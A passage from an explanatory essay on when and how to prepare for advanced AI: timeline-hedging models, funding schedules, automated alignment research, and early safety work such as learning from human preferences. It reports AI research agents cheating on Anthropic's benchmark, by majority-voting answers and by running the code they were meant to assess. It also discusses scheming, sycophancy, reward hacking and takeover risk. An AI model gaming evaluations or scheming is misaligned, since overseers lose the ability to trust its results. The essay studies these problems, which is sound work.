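The asteroid comparison fails in important ways. Astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will arrive, and everyone agrees what a collision would do and that a defence must change the asteroid's path. With AI, people disagree about the date, about how a disaster would happen and about whether one would happen at all. Not knowing the date strengthens the case for starting early, as the table shows, but not knowing how a disaster would happen weakens it, because early work may be aimed at the wrong problem. People can also delay AI, unlike an asteroid, by developing it more slowly.

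Russell also objected to the Mars comparison on other grounds. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat when they got there.

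### Waiting for a signal

Etzioni returned to the subject in a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces and answers point by point. He proposed watching for "canaries", abilities that would show human-level AI was getting close, instead of relying on a date. These included AI that sets its own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors, and assistants that can hold a real conversation on a rich topic. Once one appeared, he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

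This is a better argument than the survey argument, because someone could act on it without knowing *T*. But it works only if the lead time after the signal is at least as long as the preparation time *P*. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objects that Etzioni chose his canaries because they would show that human-level AI was near, which makes it odd to expect plenty of time afterwards. It also argues that he greatly underestimated *P* by treating off-switches as a simple engineering job. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum discussion of the same article, points out that without ample time after the signal, his own argument would imply worrying much sooner.

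At least one of Etzioni's warning signs, which he called canaries, has since appeared. AI systems now hold long conversations about almost anything, which Amazon's Alexa could not do when Etzioni tested it. Self-driving is less clear, because Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver but still have trouble with construction zones. Someone who accepted Etzioni's test in 2020 should therefore have started preparing by now.

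Etzioni also compared preparing for very unlikely disasters to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Reasoning like this can justify almost anything. Supporters of early research reply that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon was never that small, and that it was higher than the chance of a house fire, which people insure against.

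### Which work is best done early

Russell's inequality treats preparation as a single task, but some kinds of work are more valuable when done early and others are less so. Ord set out the differences in a 2014 essay, *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*.

One reason to wait is that work is less useful the longer it is done before the problem arises, an effect Ord calls nearsightedness. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another risk mattered more, that regulation was the better approach, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be less than a tenth as useful as the same research done later. He still wanted more effort to go into reducing the risk.

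Several kinds of work are more valuable early, however:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction and changing it. If people are training specialists for one particular risk when they need generalists, every year of delay produces more of the wrong specialists.
- **Self-improvement** means gaining a lasting ability. A university degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end, because there are more years in which to use it. An organisation benefits in the same way from becoming more efficient.
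- **Growth** means using work now to get more work later. Money invested at a few per cent a year could pay for twice as much labour in two or three decades. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting people might lead to a hundred later hours of work.

Serial depth is the number of stages that must be completed one after another. Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and hiring more of them does not remove that constraint. If safety research also requires a long series of stages, some of it must begin early, even at the risk of being misdirected. Ord was least sure of this factor. The examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, and nobody knew how many stages safety research would need.

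Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He relied on surveys that gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. He allowed for some early research, to find out whether the risk was real and to make the subject respectable among academics. At the end of the essay he added a further reason, which Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out. Early research is a hedge against AI coming sooner than expected, in which case few people will have worked on the problem and each extra contribution will matter more.

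Readers of a copy from the Global Priorities Project thought Ord had separated research from growth too sharply. One argued that doing interesting research attracts researchers more effectively than talking about it, which attracts people who like to talk. The same reader said that doing the work shows people which problems matter, so research can also be a form of course setting. These are good objections, and Ord had partly anticipated them. They support doing a moderate amount of varied research early more than they support committing many people to a single technical approach.

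With shorter timelines, nearsightedness matters less, because researchers can study systems that probably resemble the ones they are worried about. Growth also has less time to produce benefits. Ord still doesn't think people should abandon slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect. On his 2026 timeline, it has an 80 per cent chance of doing so before transformative AI arrives, so it keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

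### Leaving the research to AI systems

One of Ord's reasons for delay was that later researchers would have better tools. The current argument for waiting is that AI systems will soon do the research themselves. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports a common version, that most of the relevant work will happen "at crunch time" and work done now is marginal. Unlike Ng's argument, this one does not depend on human-level AI being far away. It is most persuasive if AI systems capable of doing research will arrive soon, as Lifland's group expects.

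Companies are already counting on AI to do alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls this their main strategy for alignment. Carlsmith makes the best case for it in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Making superintelligence safe may take an enormous amount of work in a very short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. But they could first build a trustworthy AI system that is as good at alignment research as the best human experts, then use many copies of it to solve the rest. Carlsmith argues that building such a system is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and probably much easier.

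Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early test. The task was to find ways for a weak AI model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, sharing their results in a forum, and scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

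The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems that the copies had not worked on, but only 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production systems, the improvement was not statistically significant. The company had deliberately chosen a problem with a single numerical score, which most alignment problems lack.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader study of ten common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AI systems acting as researchers found training methods that reduced these failures without making the model less capable, and their methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This is good evidence that AI can do much of the research on failures that people already know how to measure.

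### Who can check the work

In the April study, some copies of Claude cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Another ran the code that the model was meant to assess and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, and concluded that checking results might replace finding ideas as the main limit on alignment research.

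AI systems are not yet good enough to take over checking research. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested how well AI research agents could find cheating in research and found that they could not do it adequately. In a separate study of how people and agents create benchmarks, humans still played a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas.

Carlsmith is hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and more worried about conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it and often disagree on. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classes benchmark design as conceptual work. AI may soon be very good at raising a safety score, but someone still has to decide whether the score measures safety.

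Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that using AI to automate alignment research could go wrong even if the AI systems never try to sabotage it. Developers train AI on human approval, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some will also be mistakes no human would make. For instance, an AI doing this research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is testing that this is a test.

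People can also make errors when they combine results that are individually correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such scheming starts at 50 per cent and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that the papers provide no evidence if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5 per cent, some fifty times higher. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training.

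Human researchers make similar mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and experiments eventually showed they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct themselves, because they might discover their error only by releasing a dangerous system.

Carlsmith is hopeful that companies will put a lot of effort into this problem, because they want to automate many other kinds of work that are hard to check. AI systems can also run experiments to find out which checking methods work. But developing those methods is part of the preparation, and people have to finish enough of it before they rely on AI systems to do research. AI help could make *P* much shorter without reducing it to zero.

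In May 2026, Transformer asked alignment researchers how they would decide whether a model was ready to do safety research on its own. The researchers knew of no public test or agreed standard. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that people should already be preparing for AI that can do this research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest some experiments to begin with. In one, non-experts would use AI agents to solve research problems that scientists finished after the agents' training data ended. The experimenters would already know the right answers, so they could see which ways of reviewing the work catch the mistakes.

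## Models for dividing effort between early and late arrival

People who are unsure when human-level AI will arrive have to divide limited staff and money among several possible dates. The best division depends on how much an extra researcher would add in each case, as well as how likely each date is. Suppose late arrival is four times as likely as early arrival, but forty times as many people will have worked on safety by then. An extra researcher might do more good by preparing for the early date.

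Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given arrival date for human-level AI is correct. Hedging means giving an early date more effort than its probability alone justifies, because preparation for it is weakest. Since 2015, several researchers have tried to calculate how much hedging makes sense.

### Why extra work is worth less on a crowded problem

A charity can estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but nobody can estimate, even to within a factor of ten, the resources needed to develop an economical fusion reactor or describe human values precisely. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* proposes a simple model for such problems. Each has a hidden difficulty, *D*, and remains unsolved until people have spent *D* units of resources on it.

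If we don't know even the order of magnitude of *D*, we can start by assuming that every doubling of resources is equally likely to bring the solution. Suppose *D* lies somewhere between *x* and *y*. The chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is then

*ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an invented problem that needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. The second step costs ten times as much for the same gain.

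The slope of the formula is 1 / [*z* ln(*y/x*)], so one extra unit of work is worth about *1/r*, where *r* is the total that people will have spent by the time they need the answer. Cotton-Barratt later extended the argument from single problems to whole fields that contain many problems, as AI safety does.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applied this reasoning to AI. In the model, *S* (for "soon") is the problem of making human-level AI safe if it arrives within 20 years, and *L* (for "later") is the same problem if it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The model leaves out arrival after 70 years, when work done now would probably matter less.

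The value of an extra unit of work on either problem, *v*, is the probability *p* of facing the problem multiplied by the chance *m* that the extra unit solves it:

*v(S) = p(S) × m(S)* and *v(L) = p(L) × m(L)*

With logarithmic returns, *m* is proportional to *n/r*. Here *r* is the total work that people will have done before AI arrives, and *n* is how relevant work done now will be, which allows for nearsightedness. Dividing one value by the other gives

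*v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]*

An answer above 1 favours work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios, and a fourth for a second model.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p(S)/p(L)* | Probability of early and late arrival | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n(S)/n(L)* | Relevance of work done now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
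| *r(L)/r(S)* | Total work done by the time AI arrives | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| *h(L)/h(S)* | Work done so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work on early arrival was therefore worth about three times as much as one on late arrival, although the respondents thought late arrival more than four times as likely. This is mainly due to the factor of 10, which reflects that many more people would have time to work on the late problem.

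This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. The second model makes the opposite assumption, that the field grows exponentially from whatever work people have already done. If someone adds 1 per cent to the work done so far, the total will still be 1 per cent larger when AI arrives, whether that is in ten years or fifty. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1 per cent is worth the same however large the total is, so *r* drops out of the formula. What matters now is how much one unit adds to the existing stock of work, *h*, in proportion:

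*v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)] = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66*

Work on late arrival is now worth about one and a half times as much as work on early arrival. The models give different results because they account for later researchers differently. In the direct model, today's contribution matters less because more people will work on the problem later. In the growth model, today's researcher gets some of the credit for what later researchers do, since their work would not have happened without the earlier work.

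Cotton-Barratt thought both sets of assumptions were wrong and that the truth probably lay between them. People join a field for reasons other than the work already in it, and no field can grow exponentially forever. Cotton-Barratt took the models as weak evidence for putting more effort into preparing for early arrival. They also suggested that work on late arrival should mainly aim to attract more people, as Ord had recommended in 2014.

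Cotton-Barratt suspected that fear of looking silly would also lead people to neglect early arrival. Someone might sensibly give early arrival a 1 per cent chance and spend twenty years preparing for it. In most of the other 99 per cent of cases, it would later seem obvious that AI had never been close, and the work would look like a waste.

Another reason for hedging is that a real chance that almost nobody else will work on a problem makes extra work on it much more valuable. If *r* is the number of researcher-years others will do, the formula should use the average of *1/r*, not 1 divided by the average of *r*. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. Its average is 505, which gives an extra year a value of about 0.002. The average of 1/10 and 1/1,000 is about 0.05, some 25 times higher.

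### The same models with newer forecasts

Few forecasters would now say that late arrival is more than four times as likely as early arrival. The next table illustrates the effect of changing only the probabilities. It moves both periods forward, so "early" means by 2046 and "late" means 2046 to 2096, and keeps the other medians from 2015.

| Whose probabilities | *p(S)/p(L)* | Direct model | Growth model |
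|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's respondents, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026 | about 0.7 | about 10.5 | about 2.1 |
| Ord, 2026 | at least 1.25 | over 18 | over 3.7 |

The panel's ratio is a rough interpolation between the dates it gave. Ord's ratio is a minimum, because his median date of 2038 puts more than half the probability in the early period. He also gives a 10 per cent chance of waiting over 100 years, which leaves less than 40 per cent for the late period.

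In both models, work on early arrival is now worth more than work on late arrival. In the growth model, this reverses only if late arrival is more than three times as likely as early arrival.

But the other ratios have probably changed too. Many safety researchers now study current language models, which is most useful if AI arrives soon. If people have now done twice as much work on early arrival as on late, *h(L)/h(S)* is 0.5 instead of 3, and with the panel's probabilities the growth model gives 0.35, which favours late arrival again. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2015 exercise, so it is hard to tell which of these changes is larger.

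A 20-year period is also too long to be very useful now. It groups AI arriving in 2027 with AI arriving in 2045, although someone starting a doctorate today could help only with the second. Recent arguments are mostly about how to divide effort within those 20 years.

### Ord's portfolio

Ord's *Broad Timelines* considers the whole portfolio of work to prepare for transformative AI. As an example, he uses Kokotajlo's timeline from March 2026, which gave a 28 per cent chance of such AI arriving in the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. A government that planned only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would have a 65 per cent chance of planning for the wrong one.

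Ord strongly recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge more against early arrival. He thinks people who already work on the problem full-time hedge a great deal, and may even be betting on an early date. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what they are doing.

Long projects can have high leverage if AI arrives late, because their benefits build up over time. For example, in 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that the organization has done thousands of times as much good as he would have done by giving alone.

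Work that depends on present conditions is less useful if transformative AI arrives late. If it arrives in 2028, the US president and the main AI companies will probably be the same as today. By 2035, a crash may have ruined some of those companies, China may be making its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what regulation the public will accept. Ord therefore advises people to be less enthusiastic about plans that rely on who is in charge now.

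Ord estimates that a five-year book project keeps 80 per cent of its value, because AI has only a 20 per cent chance of arriving first. This assumes that help is worth the same whenever AI arrives. If help were instead worth five times as much when AI arrives within five years, a project that pays off immediately would be worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, compared with 0.8 for the book. The book would have to do more than 2.25 times as much good as the quick project to be the better choice, rather than more than 1.25 times under Ord's assumption.

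Ord accepts that such a multiplier exists because few people work on AI safety now, and that it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But he thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a long project can still be the better choice.

In a reply to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argues that most people should still focus on early arrival. The reader estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. The reader also thinks that early arrival is more dangerous, that work is easier to direct when less has changed, and that preparation for an early date usually remains useful if AI comes later. Another reader disputes that specialists are hedging well, arguing that they put too much work into alignment, which they may not have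 time to solve, and too little into delaying AI.

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, proposes weighting each period by how much people can do to shape the outcome, instead of asking only when AI will reach some level of ability. The post cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put about 15 per cent of the important decisions before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029 to 2032, 20 per cent in 2033 to 2036 and 40 per cent later. On these weights alone, taking a master's degree before starting work looks good, because most of the important decisions come after graduation. *Timelines to what?* then adds leverage, which raises the value of the early years and weakens the case for the degree. *Timelines to what?* still considers a degree more flexible than research aimed at late arrival, which will face more competition and also has to guess what future AI will be like.

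Some preparation is useful no matter when human-level AI arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues for looking for such work first, and supports early preparation because technical staff and monitoring capacity would still be valuable if transformative AI took until 2050. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that AI companies have an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if very capable AI arrived before 2030.

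### When success would be worth most

How well people would handle the rest of the century matters a great deal if they prevent an AI takeover, but makes no difference if AI takes over in 2027. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds this to the comparison of early and late arrival by calculating the value of safety work as the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.

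It compares three dates by which AI research might become fully automatic:

- **By the end of 2027**, one of today's leading American companies would very likely get there first. Governments would have spent little on safety, and there would be no binding international agreement.
- **By the end of 2035**, the United States would probably still lead, perhaps with different companies. Institutions would have had a decade to get used to AI like today's.
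- **By the end of 2045**, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation would probably be slower, which would leave more time to put human-level AI systems to work on safety.

Mia and Will, as the note lists them, estimated how likely the world is to reach a future close to the best possible in each case, assuming AI does not take over. They split the estimate into four steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

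| Probability, in per cent (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly everything: avoided | 76 / 80.1 | 80 / 86.5 | 75 / 80.1 |
| Other global catastrophes: avoided | 97 / 98.5 | 96 / 97 | 95 / 95.5 |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57 / 16 | 65 / 19.5 | 55 / 13.7 |
| They reflect well and reach good bargains | 50 / 34.5 | 55 / 41.6 | 40 / 40.1 |
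| All four | 21 / 4.4 | 27 / 6.8 | 16 / 4.2 |

If human-level AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, the future is worth about 29 per cent more on Mia's estimates and 54 per cent more on Will's, which Forethought summarises as 30 to 50 per cent. The main danger of a 2027 arrival is that a few people seize power during very rapid progress, while the main danger of a 2045 arrival is that authoritarian governments control more of the future. The note gives Mia's total for 2045 as 14 per cent, but the four figures behind it multiply to 16 per cent. Using 16 per cent, a 2035 arrival is about 75 per cent better than a 2045 arrival, rather than 93 per cent better.

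Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point if AI research were automated in 2035 would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if automation came in 2027 to have the same leverage. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly do this, because they can start immediately and skilled people would be scarce if automation came early. It advises them to concentrate on early arrival.

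Forethought advises funders to aim nearer 2035. A fund would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, since new organisations need time to hire and train people. With more time, it might also pay for large numbers of AI researchers. Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, plan for 2045, when it thinks humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

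These comparisons deliberately leave out how likely each date is. If someone thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, work aimed at 2027 is the better choice even if it reduces takeover risk by only about three-quarters as much as work aimed at 2035. Many forecasters moved towards 2027 after Forethought published the note in January, so the note's case for the middle date is now weaker.

Forethought also has little confidence in the numbers. It says estimates made on a different day could easily have put 2027 first, and it considers the method more important than the result.

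Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that the case for focusing on early dates depends on how dangerous AI is. If the overall risk of disaster is low, most of it probably comes from AI arriving unusually soon, so someone who wants to prevent a disaster should prepare mainly for dates well before the median. If disaster is very likely, it may be better to focus on later dates, because humanity's best chance may be that AI takes a long time to arrive.

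### How fast to spend the money

A fund also has to choose between spending now and investing to spend more later. In 2022, two contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum modelled a single fund that pays for all the work on AI safety. Each year it spends some of its money on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The fund tries to maximise

*U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt*

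Here *p(t)* is the fund's timeline and *Q(t)* is the chance that AI goes well if it arrives at time *t*. That chance depends on all the research and influence the fund has paid for by then. The discount rate *d*, set at 2 per cent a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work useless.

The best schedules mostly involved spending 5 to 35 per cent of the fund's capital each year during the 2020s, while the actual rate was at most 3 per cent. The best rate was about 35 per cent if the median date for AI was 2030 and safety was hard to achieve, but under 10 per cent if the median was 2050.

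The difference comes from the shape of *Q*. The modellers used an S-shaped curve, on which extra preparation achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. A fund facing a hard problem with plenty of time does best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If AI may arrive before then, saved money could be worthless. However, the best schedule was usually only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending just the returns on the fund's investments.

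A reviewer agreed with the general approach but found mistakes large enough to make the figures unreliable. For instance, the value of spending money after a final warning seemed to depend on whether the model used dollars or millions of dollars. The modellers replied that their main results assumed no such spending. They thought a bigger weakness was that the model mostly ignored research funded by others.

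Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a similar choice inside an AI company during the last 18 months before its AI surpasses top experts. At the start, half the company's computing power goes to making AI more capable, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety research. Gan limits how much service customers can lose and looks for the best time to move computing power from customers to safety research.

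In Gan's model, the best plan is to do most of the safety work early. Safety knowledge gained in the first months reduces the danger in all the months that follow, and customers lose less because AI models are still weaker and computing power is scarcer. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. In older economic models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, society instead moves more resources to safety as it becomes richer. Gan's result differs partly because the danger in this model ends after 18 months. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), acknowledges that the value of extra time depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

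Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks instead when people should build superintelligence if they can choose. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something else. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would increase life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so any risk below about 97 per cent would be acceptable. Waiting is often better if safety research can still lower the risk. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it, while researchers study the actual system. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. Someone who also cares about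 future generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly managed pause could make things worse.

### How much the assumptions matter

Cotton-Barratt warned that the assumption of logarithmic returns strongly affects both 2015 models. If the chance of success rose with the square root of resources instead, the value of an extra unit would be proportional to 1/√*r*, so ten times as much work would reduce that value by a factor of only 3.2. The direct model's answer would fall from 3.3 to about 1.0, making early and late work about equally valuable.

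Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess when people know almost nothing about a problem, but people often know more than that. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with an unknown part and a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of work, so the first 500 units have no chance of completing it. If AI safety is like this, a small amount of extra work on very early arrival might achieve nothing, however few other people are doing it. The S-shaped curve in the spending model has a similar effect.

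Research also involves choosing between approaches, which a model with a single hidden difficulty leaves out. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who must divide a fixed amount of effort between thinking of new approaches and pursuing existing ones. When an approach fails, it may have been a bad idea or the problem may be hard, whereas in the simpler model every failure is evidence that the problem is harder than people hoped.

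Cotton-Barratt also treated early and late arrival as independent problems, and did not know whether this assumption favoured early or late work. That depends on how well work on one transfers to the other. In the growth model, late work is worth 1 and early work 0.66. Early work becomes the better choice if it keeps more than about a third of its usefulness when AI arrives late and late work does nothing for early arrival. If transfer is equally good in both directions, late work stays ahead. The claim by Ord's reader that early work transfers better could therefore decide the matter, but the reader gave no measurements to support it.

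Most of these models, except Gan's and Bostrom's, treat the arrival date as something people can't change. If people can delay AI, the extra time may be worth more than any division of effort between fixed dates. The spending model's builders thought a fund could do little to delay early arrival, but could do more if AI was still decades away.

The inputs to these models are mostly guesses. The estimates for the 2015 models all came from people at one institute. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities, and five estimated each of the other ratios. The direct model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimates and 153 with the highest. Mia and Will's estimates of whether people with good enough values would have power differed more than threefold. The spending model has about 40 inputs, and its starting capital was based on an October 2022 estimate of the wealth available to effective altruists.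 More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the next month.

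## What became of safety research begun when human-level AI seemed decades away

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models depended partly on how relevant early safety research would still be when human-level AI arrived, which people could only guess at the time. Research from about 2014 to 2018 now provides some evidence. Most AI researchers then expected human-level AI to take decades, and nobody knew how engineers would build it. Chatbot developers now rely on some of that research, while other parts have had little use outside theory.

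### The 2015 grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity based in Boston, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. The letter linked to the research priorities that Russell and colleagues had drawn up. Some people called that agenda "anti-AI", a label Russell and colleagues rejected. Elon Musk responded to the letter by pledging $10 million for research.

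Nearly 300 applicants competed for the first grants, and 37 teams won, according to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists a total of $6.5 million for this round. That was a lot for a small field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) estimated that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which both studied these risks, each had about $1 million a year.

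Three of the winning teams worked on AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. Another studied how a system could notice that it had met a situation its designers never anticipated. Some of the money went to current issues, such as AI's economic and legal effects, as Krakovna (2018) notes in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*

Many applicants expected a long wait for advanced AI. AI Impacts wrote in its proposal that many experts thought AI would be able to do almost anything a human can "within a century". Another team, which planned to compare research aimed at different arrival dates, wrote that people would probably not have to deal with superintelligent systems "for many years", and expected those systems to have different architectures from the AI of 2015.

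Funders were already preparing for human-level AI to arrive sooner. Daniel Dewey helped the institute run the competition and then joined Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had contributed $1,186,000 to the grants. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10 per cent. The foundation therefore asked whether each piece of work would be useful if human-level AI arrived within about 20 years. Much of the research from this period was a hedge against early arrival, so it provides only partial evidence of how research aimed fifty years ahead turns out.

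Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers after a year and a half. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and the foundation considered nine others promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It had little confidence in these judgements, because it had not studied the projects in depth and Dewey was partly assessing his own earlier work. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were doing work they would have done anyway and calling it safety research. The average project received about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation expected one graduate student to cost.

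### Learning goals from human comparisons

The most widely used safety research of the period came from OpenAI and Google's DeepMind. It concerned reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward, or score. Someone has to write the formula for the reward, which is hard for many ordinary tasks. A person can easily see whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but would struggle to write a formula that rewards only backflips.

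Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's choices. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The system acts, and the software selects pairs of video clips of what it did, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
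4. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

If the reward model gives clips A and B total scores of *R(A)* and *R(B)*, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

*P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / [e^R(A) + e^R(B)]*

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the person will choose A. If the person chooses B, training adjusts the network to narrow or reverse the difference in scores. Chess rating systems similarly turn the difference between two players' ratings into a probability that one will win. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person was choosing at random, which reduces the 73 per cent to 71.

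With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, although the system never saw the true reward. It learned the backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Results on seven Atari games were less consistent. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system beat ordinary training on the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the system did, and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

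Chatbot developers had the same difficulty, since nobody can write a formula for a good answer. They had people compare two answers to the same question instead of video clips. In 2022 OpenAI used the method on GPT-3, its large language model, and found that people preferred answers from a version trained this way to those from the original, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November. Human comparisons then became a standard part of training chatbots.

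Critics of this research point out that training on human comparisons made chatbots much more useful, which attracted customers and investment and probably sped up the development of more capable AI. If so, the research gave safety researchers a way to communicate goals to AI systems but left them less time to work on other problems.

One reply is that companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions and would soon have found this method or a similar one. The 2017 work partly supports this. Christiano and colleagues list research on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011, and say that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as one from 2012. Their main contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks. But if companies would soon have developed the method anyway, safety researchers deserve less credit for making AI easier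 to direct as well as less blame for speeding it up.

### Two of the "concrete problems"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five ways a machine-learning system could cause an accident and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
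| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because nobody has time to check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

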